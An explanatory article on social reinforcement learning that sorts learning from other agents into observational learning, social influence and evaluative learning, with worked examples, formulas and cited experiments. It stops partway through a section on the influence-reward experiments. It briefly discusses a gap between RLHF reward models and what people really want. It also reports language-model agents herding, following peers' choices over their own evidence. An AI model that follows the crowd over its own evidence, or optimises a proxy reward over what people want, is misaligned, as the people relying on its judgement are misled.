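# Observational Learning, Social Influence and Evaluative Learning: Three Ways of Learning from Other Agents in Reinforcement Learning

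## Learning from other agents, and the division into three kinds

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a computer program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. In the textbook version, the agent learns alone. Social reinforcement learning studies agents that also learn from other agents, human or artificial. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) divides the field into three kinds. In observational learning, an agent watches what others do and what happens to them. In social influence, it learns to act in ways that change what others do. In evaluative learning, it learns from the rewards and punishments that others give for its behaviour.

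### Reward, value and regret

Suppose a delivery robot starts each trip at a junction in an office building. If it turns left, it immediately reaches a nearby office and earns 1 point for the delivery. If it turns right, it must take two more steps along a corridor to reach a far office, where a delivery earns 3 points. The robot's position is the *state*, a turn or a step forward is an *action*, and the points are the *reward*. The robot chooses actions according to its *policy*, which assigns a probability to each action in every state.

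The *value* of a state is the total reward the robot can expect from there on if it follows its policy. Later rewards usually count for less, and a *discount factor* γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much less. A reward one step later counts γ times as much, and a reward two steps later counts γ² times as much. With γ = 0.9, turning right at the junction is worth 0.9² × 3 = 2.43 points and turning left is worth 1, so the robot should turn right. With γ = 0.5, turning right is worth 0.75, so the robot should turn left to the nearby office.

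The robot starts without this information, so it has to try both turns. For example, it can pick a random action with a probability that shrinks over time, and otherwise pick the action that has looked best so far. *Regret* is the total reward lost by not choosing the best action from the start. Suppose the far office is the better choice, and count the points without discounting. A robot that turns left on its first 20 trips and right on every later trip loses 2 points on each of the first 20, so its regret stops growing at 40. A robot that always turns left loses 2 points on every trip, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of trips. Researchers call this linear regret, and it means the agent has failed to learn.

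Regret after T trips is the number of times the agent chose each action, multiplied by how far that action falls short of the best one, summed over all actions. Ghasemi and Crowley give the example of UCB1, a standard algorithm for repeated choices among fixed options, whose regret stays below a constant times √(T ln T). As T grows a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000, √(T ln T) grows only about fourteenfold, so the bound on average regret per trip keeps falling.

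The standard model of one agent in such a situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, write it as a list of five things, ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- P gives the transitions: the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the agent ends up in state s′ after taking action a in state s.
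- R is the reward function, which assigns a number to each such step.
- γ is the discount factor.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The value of a state s under a policy π is V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps from s, and E is the average over all random outcomes while the agent follows π. The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest value. Much larger problems have the same form. Zhang and colleagues use the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the state is the image on the screen, the actions are the character's moves and the reward is the game score.

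### Where other agents come in

An MDP models a single decision-maker. The usual model for several is a Markov game, and reinforcement learning by several agents in a shared environment is called multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) defines the Markov game as ⟨S, T, A, r⟩. At each step, every agent k chooses its own action aᵏ from A. These form a joint action a, and the transition function T(s′ | a, s) gives the probability of the next state. Each agent then receives its own reward rᵏ(a, s), which may depend on the others' actions, and tries to maximise its own discounted total reward. In this version, each agent sees only part of the state.

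If a second robot is at the junction and both turn right, they block each other in the corridor and neither delivers, so the best turn for one depends on the other's policy. As long as the second robot's policy stays fixed, the first still faces an ordinary MDP in which the other robot is a moving obstacle. Once the second robot learns too, that MDP keeps changing. But the definition of a Markov game requires only that the robots' actions affect each other, so neither robot has to learn *from* the other.

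Other agents can also influence learning through the reward. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training language models. People compare pairs of the model's outputs and mark the better one in each pair. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred outputs higher scores. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In MDP terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the reward is the reward model's score. An AI model can replace the human judges. RLHF relies on the assumption that, with enough human judgements, the reward model will come close to what people really want. Ghasemi and Crowley spell out this assumption in order to argue against it.

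### The three kinds

Ghasemi and Crowley divide learning from other agents into three kinds in an appendix on terminology. Observational learning is learning "by observing the actions or outcomes of others". Their examples are imitation learning, in which the learner reproduces a demonstrator's actions, and inverse reinforcement learning, in which it infers from those actions what reward the demonstrator is probably pursuing. Social influence is "learning to act in ways that affect the behavior of other agents". Psychologists usually use the phrase for the opposite, when others change the person. Evaluative learning is learning from "explicit feedback signals (rewards/punishments) generated by other agents". Ghasemi and Crowley study this last kind with a model they call the Social MDP, in which the true reward stays hidden and a set of evaluators supplies the feedback. The "objective decoupling"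 of their title is a lasting gap between that true reward and what the learner maximises.

The delivery robot could learn in all three ways. It might watch an experienced robot turn right every morning and come back with 3 points. It might learn to wait at the junction after discovering that the other robot then goes ahead to the nearby office and leaves the corridor free. An office manager might also press a green or a red button after each trip, and the robot would learn to do whatever gets the green button pressed.

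Two questions separate the kinds: what comes from the other agent, and what does the learner do with it?

| Kind | What comes from the other agent | What the learner does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Observational learning | Its behaviour, or what that behaviour led to | Copies it, or infers from it what to do |
| Social influence | Its reaction to the learner's actions | Picks actions that bring about a reaction |
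| Evaluative learning | Its judgement of the learner's behaviour | Treats the judgement as reward and maximises it |

Some cases are hard to classify without asking both what information an agent gets from others and how it uses that information. In one experiment by Jaques and colleagues, each agent watches the others and fits a model that predicts their next actions. Observational learning also draws on others' behaviour, but these agents don't copy what they see. Each agent uses its model to estimate its influence on the others, by predicting how they would have acted if it had acted differently, and it earns extra reward for actions that have a large influence.

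Learning can be observational even when the learner receives a reward signal from another agent. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), language-model agents keep libraries of skills and may observe a peer in any round. The observer adds the peer's latest skill to its own library and sees the reward that the peer received for it. This is observational learning because the reward is a score of the peer's behaviour, not the learner's.

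Some events belong to two kinds at once, because the division classifies what each learner is doing. In the games that Jaques and colleagues use, agents collect apples and can fire a "fining beam" at one another. Each shot takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. A target that learns to avoid fines is learning from another agent's punishment, while a shooter that learns to fire because fines change the target's behaviour is learning social influence.

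Nearly all reward comes from another agent in the sense that somebody designed it, as with the delivery robot's points scheme. That scheme does not count as evaluative feedback, because its designer fixed it in advance and never judged anything this robot did. RLHF is closer to a borderline case than it may seem. People judge actual outputs, but during the reinforcement learning itself the score comes from a model fitted to those judgements. It makes most sense to call this indirect evaluative learning, and Ghasemi and Crowley treat RLHF as a central case.

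Work that does not use the three-way division also gives some support for separating learning about others from acting on them. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) deals with games in which players hold hidden roles, talk and vote. A simulator can train an agent to read the other players by comparing its beliefs about their roles with the true ones and giving feedback as soon as it makes an inference. Training an agent to influence the others requires feedback that connects its message to a change in their votes, because whether the message worked depends on how they took it and whether their later votes moved the intended way. Reading hidden roles is not quite observational learning, since the agent is not picking up a skill. But an agent can become good at it and still be unable to influence anyone, which is a good reason to keep influence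 as a separate category.

### Where the division comes from

The three-way division is a recent convenience, not an established standard. In February 2026, Ghasemi and Crowley presented it as a taxonomy "often seen in works like Jaques et al. (2019)". That paper, which appeared at a machine learning conference, contains no such taxonomy in its main text or supplements. Jaques and colleagues mention in their introduction how much social learning matters to humans, and they review earlier attempts to give agents social rewards, but their subject is social influence. The paper is therefore a fair source for that one kind of learning, but not for the three-way division.

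Natasha Jaques's doctoral thesis, *Social and affective machine learning* (Jaques, 2020), comes closer. Its abstract describes three parts. In the first, agents learn from their causal influence on other agents. In the second, agents learn from people's facial expressions and the sentiment of their writing. The third is about recognising such signals. The thesis therefore covers influence and something like evaluation, though the signals are implicit, whereas Ghasemi and Crowley's definition requires explicit ones. None of the three parts is specifically about observation.

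The thesis also shows a weakness in the division, which is that two of the kinds can overlap. A learner that treats people's smiles as its score is learning from evaluation, but it is also learning how to produce that reaction, which is social influence by the definition above.

Since 2024 Jaques has run the Social Reinforcement Learning lab at the University of Washington, which uses the term more broadly, for "algorithms that leverage social information in both human-AI and multi-agent interactions". The lab's listed research areas include MARL, cooperation between people and AI, modelling other agents' goals, and, as separate entries, RLHF and "social learning". The field's name predates all of this work. In the early 2000s researchers described Cobot, a chat-room program that learned from its users' approval, as a "social reinforcement learning agent".

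Ghasemi and Crowley probably put the list together mainly to show where their own work belongs. The appendix does this well by distinguishing evaluative learning from the other two kinds and from MARL. They do not argue that the three kinds cover every way of learning from other agents.

### Other ways to divide the field

Many researchers distinguish only between learning alone and learning from others, and by learning from others they mean observation. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) contrasts social learning, in which agents gather information by observing others, with learning from reward by trial and error. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) compares simulated agents that search for rewards on their own with agents that observe an expert. RLHF would not count as social learning in this sense, so it helps to check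 which sense a recent paper uses.

*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different set of three: observational, imitation and interactive learning. An observational learner combines what it has seen others do with its own knowledge, while an imitator tries to reproduce the behaviour. In interactive learning, all the participants are involved at the same time, and each is both a source and a receiver of information. In the paper's formal version, each of n models updates its internal state from an observation of the environment and the social information it has just received. An exchange function maps the current states of all n models to the social information each one receives.

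This scheme distinguishes kinds of learning by whether the roles are fixed or mutual. It puts approval and disapproval under interactive learning, along with inclusion in a group and exclusion from it. That suits the study of groups of language-model agents, which Ferrarotti and colleagues have in mind, but it suits RLHF badly, because in RLHF one side judges and the other learns. Their diagram puts RLHF in an earlier phase, before the agent meets any other agents.

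Ferrarotti and colleagues credit their three categories to a psychology article, *Cultural learning* (Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner, 1993), but that article instead distinguishes imitative, instructed and collaborative learning. In imitative learning, the learner adopts part of a demonstrator's way of doing something. In instructed learning, the learner internalises a teacher's instructions and later uses them to guide itself. In collaborative learning, peers build something that neither had before. The article calls all three cultural learning, which is narrower than social learning because the learner has to take the other person's perspective. For example, a young animal learns socially but not culturally when it follows its mother to food and then works out alone how to get at it.

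The 1993 list has no separate category for rewards and punishments. In *Cultural Learning Redux*, Tomasello (2016) conceded that the theory had neglected how strongly a culture presses children to behave in approved ways. He cites experiments in which young children correct a puppet that plays a game by the wrong rules. Such correction is close to evaluation, but Tomasello treats it as part of conformity and adds no fourth kind. So the two divisions split the subject differently, although they look alike and share a citation, and neither matches the one that Ghasemi and Crowley use.

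Zhang and colleagues sort by the signal that a human trainer gives. Their survey covers five forms of guidance:

- evaluative feedback, where the trainer watches the agent and reacts at once to each decision
- preferences, where the trainer compares two behaviours and picks the better
- high-level goals, where the trainer supplies the goal and the agent finds the actions
- demonstrations that show the sequence of states but not the actions
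- attention, meaning what the trainer attends to during the task

The survey's classification is finer than the three-way division in some places. Ghasemi and Crowley count both a red or green button and a choice between two outputs as evaluative learning, but the button rates a single decision, while the choice shows only which of two behaviours is better. The survey is also narrower in scope, since it covers only human trainers who are trying to help and so leaves out social influence.

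For a study of what goes wrong when agents learn from one another, the three-way division has a practical advantage over these alternatives because it separates out the case in which other agents supply the quantity that the learner maximises. Ferrarotti and colleagues include that case under mutual interaction, and Zhang and colleagues split it between two of their five forms.

The clearest gap in the three-way division is instruction. If the office manager tells the delivery robot to take the corridor on the right, the manager has not demonstrated anything or judged any trip, and the robot is not trying to change what the manager does. Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner have a category for instruction, and Zhang and colleagues come close with high-level goals. Unless we stretch observational learning to include listening, learning from instruction belongs to none of the three kinds.

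## Observational learning: using what others do

In observational learning, the demonstrator need not intend to teach or even know that anyone is watching.

### What a watcher can learn

When the delivery robot sees an experienced robot turn right and come back with 3 points, it can use this in at least four ways:

- It can copy the action and turn right itself, which is *imitation*.
- It can work out the goal behind the action, for example that the other robot was heading for the far office, as in *inverse reinforcement learning*.
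- It can note the outcome and expect 3 points for the same trip. Psychologists call this *vicarious reinforcement*.
- It can learn about the building, for example that the corridor is open today. That helps even if its own destination is somewhere else.

The simplest method of imitation is *behavioural cloning*. Developers record a dataset D of the states s that the demonstrator was in and the action a that it took in each. Training then adjusts the parameters θ of the learner's policy π to minimise

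L(θ) = E[−log π(a | s; θ)],

where E is the average over D. If the policy gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.5, the loss for that example is 0.69, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. The formula contains no reward, so training cannot reveal that the demonstrator is doing badly. Nor does D cover every state. After a small mistake the robot may be somewhere the demonstrator never went, where a second mistake is more likely, and the errors compound.

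Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an MDP without a reward function and demonstrations from an expert's policy πₑ. The problem is to find a reward function R under which the expert's policy is optimal. This means that V(s; πₑ, R) ≥ V(s; π, R) for every state s and every policy π, where V(s; π, R) is the value of state s under policy π and reward function R. The learner then runs ordinary reinforcement learning on R. If someone blocks a corridor on the expert's route, a robot that has inferred the goal can look for another route, while a robot that has cloned the expert's turn into the corridor will probably drive into the barrier.

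Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Researchers therefore add assumptions, for example that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017) warn in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* that these assumptions may not match the true reward, and that planning can amplify small errors in the inferred reward.

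Vicarious reinforcement avoids this inference, because the learner sees the payoff directly. In one experiment in *From Solo to Social Learning*, ten agents repeatedly chose among 25 options with different average payoffs. A simple algorithm that could also see a peer's last choice and its payoff earned 25.68 more over 100 rounds than a similar algorithm working alone, mainly because it found good options sooner. Watching can also be safer than trying. *Deception in Social Learning* (2021), a review, points out that agents can learn to avoid unsafe states from the experience of others. (Seeing another agent *punished* is a borderline case, since the outcome is then somebody's judgement.)

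Learning about the environment is the form of observational learning least like copying. Borsa and colleagues take the distinction between the two from the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who in 1993 separated imitation, in which animals learn about behaviour by watching others, from social learning in which they learn about their surroundings.

### Learning from a teacher without modelling it

Behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning are designed to learn from demonstrations. Borsa and colleagues instead asked whether an ordinary reinforcement learning agent would learn from a teacher that merely shared its environment. The learner had to find a goal hidden in one of eight corners of two rooms, and the goal's location changed with each episode. The teacher always knew the location. The learner was rewarded only for reaching the goal, not for following the teacher.

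The learner needs no special machinery for this. Split its state into a part x that it controls, such as its own position, and a part y that shows the teacher. If the teacher's policy πₑ is fixed, the learner still faces an ordinary MDP, and its transitions factorise:

P(x′, y′ | x, y, a) = P(x′ | x, a) · P(y′ | y, πₑ).

A policy that uses both x and y can ignore y, so the best such policy is at least as good as the best policy that uses x alone. It is better only if the teacher's movements carry information that the learner lacks.

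The experiments were consistent with this. When the learner could see the goal, having a teacher made no difference to its final performance. When the goal was hidden, learners with and without a teacher did equally well at first, but those with a teacher later did better. In a larger layout with two more rooms, learners without a teacher sometimes never found the hidden goal, while those that could follow a teacher almost always did.

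In a version where the learner saw only its immediate surroundings, it learned to approach the teacher and follow it to the goal, even in a nine-room layout it had never seen. But when the researchers removed the teacher, the learner waited in its starting room for the teacher to appear. The researchers then hid the teacher during training with a probability that rose in steps from 0.25 to 1, after which the learner could do the task alone.

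### Why standard agents ignore experts

Borsa's teacher had information that the learner could not get. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2021) studied a harder case, in which the experts saw no more than the learner but were better at the task. Standard agents mostly failed to learn from these experts.

The reason lies in how these agents update. Imagine a task where an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and gets no reward before the goal. An expert opens the door in view of a novice. A common class of methods, policy gradients, changes the novice's policy after the episode in the direction

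Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Rₜ,

where ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change that makes action aₜ more likely, and Rₜ is the discounted reward that followed it. If the novice never reached the goal, every Rₜ is 0 and so is the sum. The novice has seen exactly what it needed to see, and its policy does not change. Methods that estimate the value of each action have a similar problem, because after many episodes without reward all their estimates shrink towards 0. Borsa's learner escaped this trap because it could reach the hidden goal without help by searching the corners, so it did get some reward to learn from.

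Ndousse and colleagues made two changes. First, they added a training task in which the agent had to predict its next view of the world from its current view and its action. The prediction error is large when an expert does something new, so the network learns from the event even without reward. To predict well, the network must also implicitly capture how the experts move. The task does not reward the agent for copying them.

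The other change was to the environment, a grid called Goal Cycle. Agents had to visit three identical-looking goals in a hidden order. They earned 1 point for the first goal and for each correct one after it, and lost 1.5 for each wrong one, which penalised trial and error. Agents changed colour from red to blue as they collected rewards, so a novice could see which ones were doing well.

Agents trained alone, even with the prediction task, all learned to stop after one goal, for a total of 1 point. So did agents trained beside experts without the prediction task. With both experts and the prediction task, agents outperformed the experts in most of the five training runs, although some runs failed completely. The successful novices waited while an expert incurred the penalties of finding the order, and then followed it. When the researchers removed the penalty for wrong goals, agents no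 longer learned to rely on experts.

The benefit carried over to new tasks. A task with four goals has six possible orders instead of two, and the original experts did badly because they kept visiting goals in the wrong order. Agents trained by behavioural cloning had learned only a route, and they did worse still. The social learners had learned when to follow an expert, so they did better than both groups by watching new experts who knew the four-goal task.

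They too became dependent on experts. After about 500,000 episodes, one agent had stopped exploring when alone. Switching its training to 75% solo episodes fixed this, and it then did better alone than agents that had always trained alone.

### Remembering what the expert did

Following an expert is less useful than remembering the lesson once the expert has gone. Google DeepMind researchers aimed for both in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023). They built a three-dimensional version of Goal Cycle with random terrain and obstacles, and measured success with a score for *cultural transmission*:

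CT = ½ · (F − S)/E + ½ · (H − S)/E.

E is the expert's score. F, H and S are the agent's scores when the expert is present for the whole episode, for the first half only, and not at all. An agent that ignores the expert scores about 0. One that follows perfectly but remembers nothing has F = E, H = E/2 and S = 0, so it scores 0.75. One that also continues perfectly after the expert leaves scores 1.

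The agent needed a memory, an expert to follow during training and the extra task of predicting the expert's position. If any one of these was missing, it earned nothing. The expert also had to vanish at random during training, which forced the agent to remember. For complex terrain, the difficulty had to increase gradually. The finished agent could watch a human player in an unfamiliar world and keep repeating the route after the player left, although the only human demonstrator was a member of the team.

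To check that the agent got its route from the expert, the researchers used tasks in which the same circuit could be completed equally well in either direction. In 1,000 trials, every circuit the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown it.

In simple worlds, the CT score rose to 0.75 during training as the agent learned to follow, then towards 1 as it learned to remember. It then fell back towards 0 while the agent's total score kept rising, because the agent could now find the right order by experimenting on its own. A CT score near 0 can therefore mean either that an agent cannot learn from an expert or that it no longer needs one.

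### The multi-agent Craftax result

That ambiguity matters for the most discouraging result in this area, which comes from *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025). Ye, Tao and Jaques built a multi-agent version of Craftax, a game similar to Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools, fight monsters and try to complete 22 achievements. They trained new agents beside a pre-trained expert, with and without a version of the prediction task from Ndousse and colleagues. The control agents shared the world with the expert but could not see the expert.

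| Training condition | Mean achievements per episode |
|---|---|
| Expert invisible | 15.44 |
| Expert visible | 14.44 |
| Expert visible, with prediction task | 15.44 |
| The expert itself | 15.84 |

The CT scores were −0.056 without the prediction task and −0.010 with it, both within the margin of error of 0. Ye and colleagues conclude that existing methods do not let agents learn from experts in this game. They suspect that distance is part of the cause, since agents drifted out of each other's view. But agents rewarded for staying close completed fewer achievements.

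A simpler explanation may be that there was very little to learn from the expert, which was only 0.4 achievements ahead of agents that could not see it. In Goal Cycle, by contrast, agents without help never got past the first goal. The Craftax result shows that putting an expert in a complex world is not enough, but agents might still learn from an expert that was far ahead of them.

Agents in Craftax did benefit from one another by finding and using objects that others had left behind, which does not require watching anyone. When several agents trained together from scratch, more than 90% of their uses of a crafting table involved a table that another agent had built.

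### How people use a watched action

*The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020) compares three accounts of how observing another person's actions affects learning. Participants repeatedly chose between two symbols, one of which won more often. On some turns they saw what another player chose, but not whether that player won, which rules out vicarious reinforcement. The other player was in fact a computer that picked the better symbol either 80% or 20% of the time.

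| Model | What a watched choice changes | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Decision biasing | The learner's next choice | Briefly |
| Model-based imitation | The learner's estimate of what the demonstrator values, which then biases the learner's choices | Over many choices |
| Value shaping | The learner's own estimate of the option's value | Over many choices |

Value shaping uses the rule

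Q(d) ← Q(d) + α · [1 − Q(d)],

where d is the option that the demonstrator chose, Q(d) is the learner's estimate of its value and α sets how strongly the learner imitates. With α = 0.2, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after one demonstration and 0.68 after two. The learner treats the choice as if it had tried the option itself and won. This is still observational learning, since the demonstrator has not judged anything that the learner did.

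In both original experiments (24 and 44 people), value shaping fitted best when the demonstrator was skilled. It also fitted best in data from a third experiment with 302 people. Decision biasing failed because it could not reproduce how imitation persisted over several of the learner's own choices. When the demonstrator was unskilled, a model with no imitation fitted best. People also gave less weight to the choices they watched than to their own results, even when the demonstrator was better than they were. Because each choice in the task was a single step, the experiments cannot distinguish a change in value from a lasting change in the policy itself.

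Simulations with longer tasks support the same conclusion. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, learners that used value shaping reached the expert's level and stayed there after the expert left. Learners that used decision biasing did worse because they learned values only in the narrow region the expert's path covered.

### Choosing when to watch and whom to copy

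Watching another agent takes time, and that agent may have a different goal. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* models the choice of whether to watch with a treasure hunt, in which moving carries a penalty and watching another player for one step carries a smaller one. The other player knows which wizard holds the amulet that opens a barrier, but may want a different treasure. After each step, the model updates its belief about the other player's goal according to how likely a player with that goal would be to take that step. It then simulates what the other player would do next and watches only if the expected saving exceeds the penalty for watching.

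The model's predictions of how long people would watch correlated with how long they actually watched (r = 0.83). On one map people watched for about 3 steps, because an early turn revealed the amulet's location. With two more wizards on the map, they watched for 7 steps. When the other player's route could not help them, most people did not watch at all. Models that ignored the other player's goal watched for too long.

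In another approach, the learner judges demonstrators by its own experience. Najar and colleagues found that people's trust was best described by a rule in which imitation strengthens when the demonstrator picks what the learner already thinks is best, and weakens otherwise. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar idea into an algorithm for a learner that sees other agents' choices but not their rewards.

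The learner keeps two sets of probabilities. From its own rewards, it computes p(a), the probability that option a is the best. From watching agent i, it estimates qᵢ(a), how often that agent picks a. It then gives each agent the score

Zᵢ = Σₐ p(a) · qᵢ(a)^(1/c),

where c is a constant between 0 and 1, and acts on the suggestion of the agent with the highest score, or on its own beliefs if those score highest. Suppose there are two options, p is 0.7 and 0.3, and c = 0.5. An agent that picks the first option 90% of the time scores 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.1² = 0.57. An agent that picks the second 90% of the time scores 0.25. The learner then picks each option with a probability proportional to its term in the chosen agent's sum, so it picks the first option 99.5% of the time. It has used a consistent demonstrator to sharpen a belief that it already half held.

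In simulations with ten options, this learner soon ignored agents that chose at random or always chose the worst option. Early on, it often copied an agent that always picked the second-best option, but it stopped once it had identified the best option from its own rewards. Two rival methods, which assume that other agents are useful on average, did badly when most agents were irrelevant. However, because this learner is more cautious, one of the rivals usually learned faster when the demonstrator was perfect.

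### When the learner's own reward exposes a bad model

Suppose the delivery robot copies a robot that always turns left. It earns 1 point per trip but can't tell from that reward alone that 3 points were available. It can learn from its own reward that it copied a bad example only if it also tries turning right and keeps learning from the result. A robot trained purely by behavioural cloning does neither.

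The difference in quality must also be large enough to notice. In the two original experiments by Najar and colleagues, people imitated more when the demonstrator was right 80% of the time than when it was right 20% of the time. In the third experiment, the two demonstrators differed in accuracy by only about 20 percentage points, and people adjusted their imitation only if they had been told the demonstrators' IQ scores.

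Reward came too late to stop DeepMind's agent from copying a bad expert. When the expert showed it a wrong route, the agent followed it and kept repeating it after the expert had gone, although it lost a point for each wrong goal. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to its training, which included only near-perfect experts, so the agent never had to learn to ignore a bad one. They suggest training with experts of varied quality and with different goals. Ndousse's novices kept learning alongside imperfect experts and did better than agents trained alone, but they beat those experts in only one run in five.

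Adding more demonstrators does not help if most of them share a fault, as Ghasemi and Crowley found with a learner that imitated a biased majority of evaluators.

Even a good demonstrator can be a bad model if the learner does not know why the demonstrator acts as it does. The experienced robot may turn left because its battery is low. A robot with a full battery that copies the turn gives up 2 points, although the demonstrator made no mistake. Inferring the demonstrator's goal can prevent this, but a learner's behaviour may not show whether it has inferred the goal. Bhoopchand and colleagues could not tell whether their agent had remembered the order of the goals or just a path through the terrain, which would be useless if the goals moved.

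### Herding

Copying can fail even when every agent reasons correctly. Suppose one of two corridors is clear, each equally likely, and robots must choose between them one after another. Each robot has a private sensor reading that is right two times in three. It also sees which corridor each earlier robot chose, but not their readings or outcomes. If the evidence is balanced, a robot follows its own reading.

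Suppose the first robot follows its sensor and goes left. If the second robot's sensor also indicates left, it goes left too. The third robot can infer two readings for left. Even if its own sensor indicates right, the odds are 2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1 in favour of left, so it goes left whatever its reading. The fourth robot therefore learns nothing new from the third's choice, and every later robot is in the same position. Economists call this an *information cascade*.

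The first two robots are both wrong with probability ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9, and both right with probability 4/9. Otherwise they disagree, their choices cancel out, and the next pair starts afresh. The line therefore ends up in the wrong corridor with probability (1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5, which is better than the 1/3 error rate of a robot on its own. But if 100 robots had taken a majority vote based on their readings, they would have been wrong less than once in a thousand. The robots' own rewards do not help here, because each robot chooses only once and the later ones never see what it found.

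Language models also herd. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents based on 13 models chose four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents saw how many recommendations each song already had, while independent agents did not. Seeing the counts shifted recommendations away from what the independent agents preferred. By the study's main measure, this shift was on average about nine times as large as in an earlier experiment with people when songs appeared in random order, and four times as large when the most popular songs came first. When the most popular songs came first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did, for all 13 models.

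The comparison with people is rough, since the people listened to songs and downloaded them. Models with higher scores on a general capability index herded less, so stronger models may do better. The result is more worrying than the corridor example because these agents could read the lyrics themselves, so they had good evidence of their own and still followed the crowd.

Herding can occur even when agents choose repeatedly and payoffs are visible, although both conditions should make it less likely. *From Solo to Social Learning* also tested three language models in its 25-option experiment. When agents based on one of these models, GPT-OSS-20B, copied a peer's option, that option was better than their own best find in 93% of comparable cases. Yet they earned 21% less over 100 rounds than agents that could not see their peers. Copying usually helped the individual agent, but the group settled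 on a few options early and stopped looking for better ones. Some agents also used so much of their computing budget deciding whom to copy that they had none left to act. Agents forced to search independently on 15% of turns still did no better than solo learners.

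## Social influence: acting to change what others do

In social influence, an agent learns to change what others do. For example, the delivery robot waits at the junction so that the other robot goes ahead.

### Two literatures with one name

A psychologist studying social influence in this scene would probably look at the robot whose behaviour changed. Most psychological research under this name studies the people being influenced, and it distinguishes two reasons why they change. Hofmans and van den Bos (2022), in *Social learning across adolescence*, describe *informational influence* as updating beliefs about facts, as when you put on an extra jacket because people outside are wearing one. *Normative influence* comes from expecting social reward or punishment, as when you order vegetarian soup because your new friends all do and you want to fit in.

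In the three-way division, the person with the jacket is learning by observation, and the person with the soup is closer to evaluative learning, although the friends may never have expressed an opinion. Neither is social influence in the reinforcement learning sense. *Characterization of the Core Determinants of Social Influence* (Lee and Chung, 2022) reviews computational models of how people respond to others and explicitly leaves out how people decide to exert influence. It is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. For example, a finding that anxious people conform more describes who might be influenced, not how anyone learns to influence others.

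### A reward for influence

Jaques and colleagues turned influence into a number that an agent can maximise. Take two agents, k and j, where k acts first and j can respond to k's action. The calculation has four steps:

1. Agent k takes an action aₖ. Agent j now has a probability for each of its own actions, p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ), where sⱼ is what j can see. This is j's *conditional policy*.
2. Replace k's action with a *counterfactual* one, which k could have taken but didn't, and work out j's probabilities again. Everything else, including j's memory, stays the same.
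3. Average j's probabilities over all of k's possible actions, weighted by how likely k was to take each. The result, p(aⱼ | sⱼ), is j's *marginal policy*. It is the best forecast of j's action for someone who does not know what k did.
4. Measure how far the conditional policy is from the marginal policy.

For the last step, Jaques and colleagues mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities p and q, it is the sum of p · ln(p/q) over all actions, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. With several other agents, k's influence reward is the sum

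cₖ = Σⱼ KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ].

The agent then maximises αe + βc, where e is the reward from the environment and α and β are weights.

Suppose k picks A or B with equal chance. Agent j goes left with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B, and otherwise goes right. The marginal probability of left is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If k picks A, its influence reward is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats,

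where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. By symmetry, B earns the same. If j ignored k, the reward would be 0. If j always went left after A and right after B, it would be ln 2, or about 0.69.

The average of this reward over k's actions is the *mutual information* between the two agents' actions:

I(Aₖ; Aⱼ | s) = Σ p(aₖ | s) · KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ p(aⱼ | s) ].

Mutual information measures how much you learn about one agent's action by seeing the other's. In the example it is also 0.37, because both of k's actions earn the same reward. Jaques and colleagues reward k for each action separately so that k can learn which of its actions influenced the other agent.

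The formula favours agents whose behaviour varies in a way that others respond to. Suppose k picks A 90% of the time and j responds as before. The marginal probability of left rises to 0.82, so A earns only 0.025 nats, while the rare action B earns 1.24. An agent that always takes the same action earns nothing, even if the others depend on it completely.

### The Cleanup and Harvest experiments

Jaques and colleagues first tested the idea in a small environment where one agent was trapped in a box and a second agent could either open the box or collect apples. After training without the influence reward, the free agent never opened the box, but with the reward it did so in 88% of episodes. Opening the box earned influence reward because freeing another agent greatly changes what that agent does.

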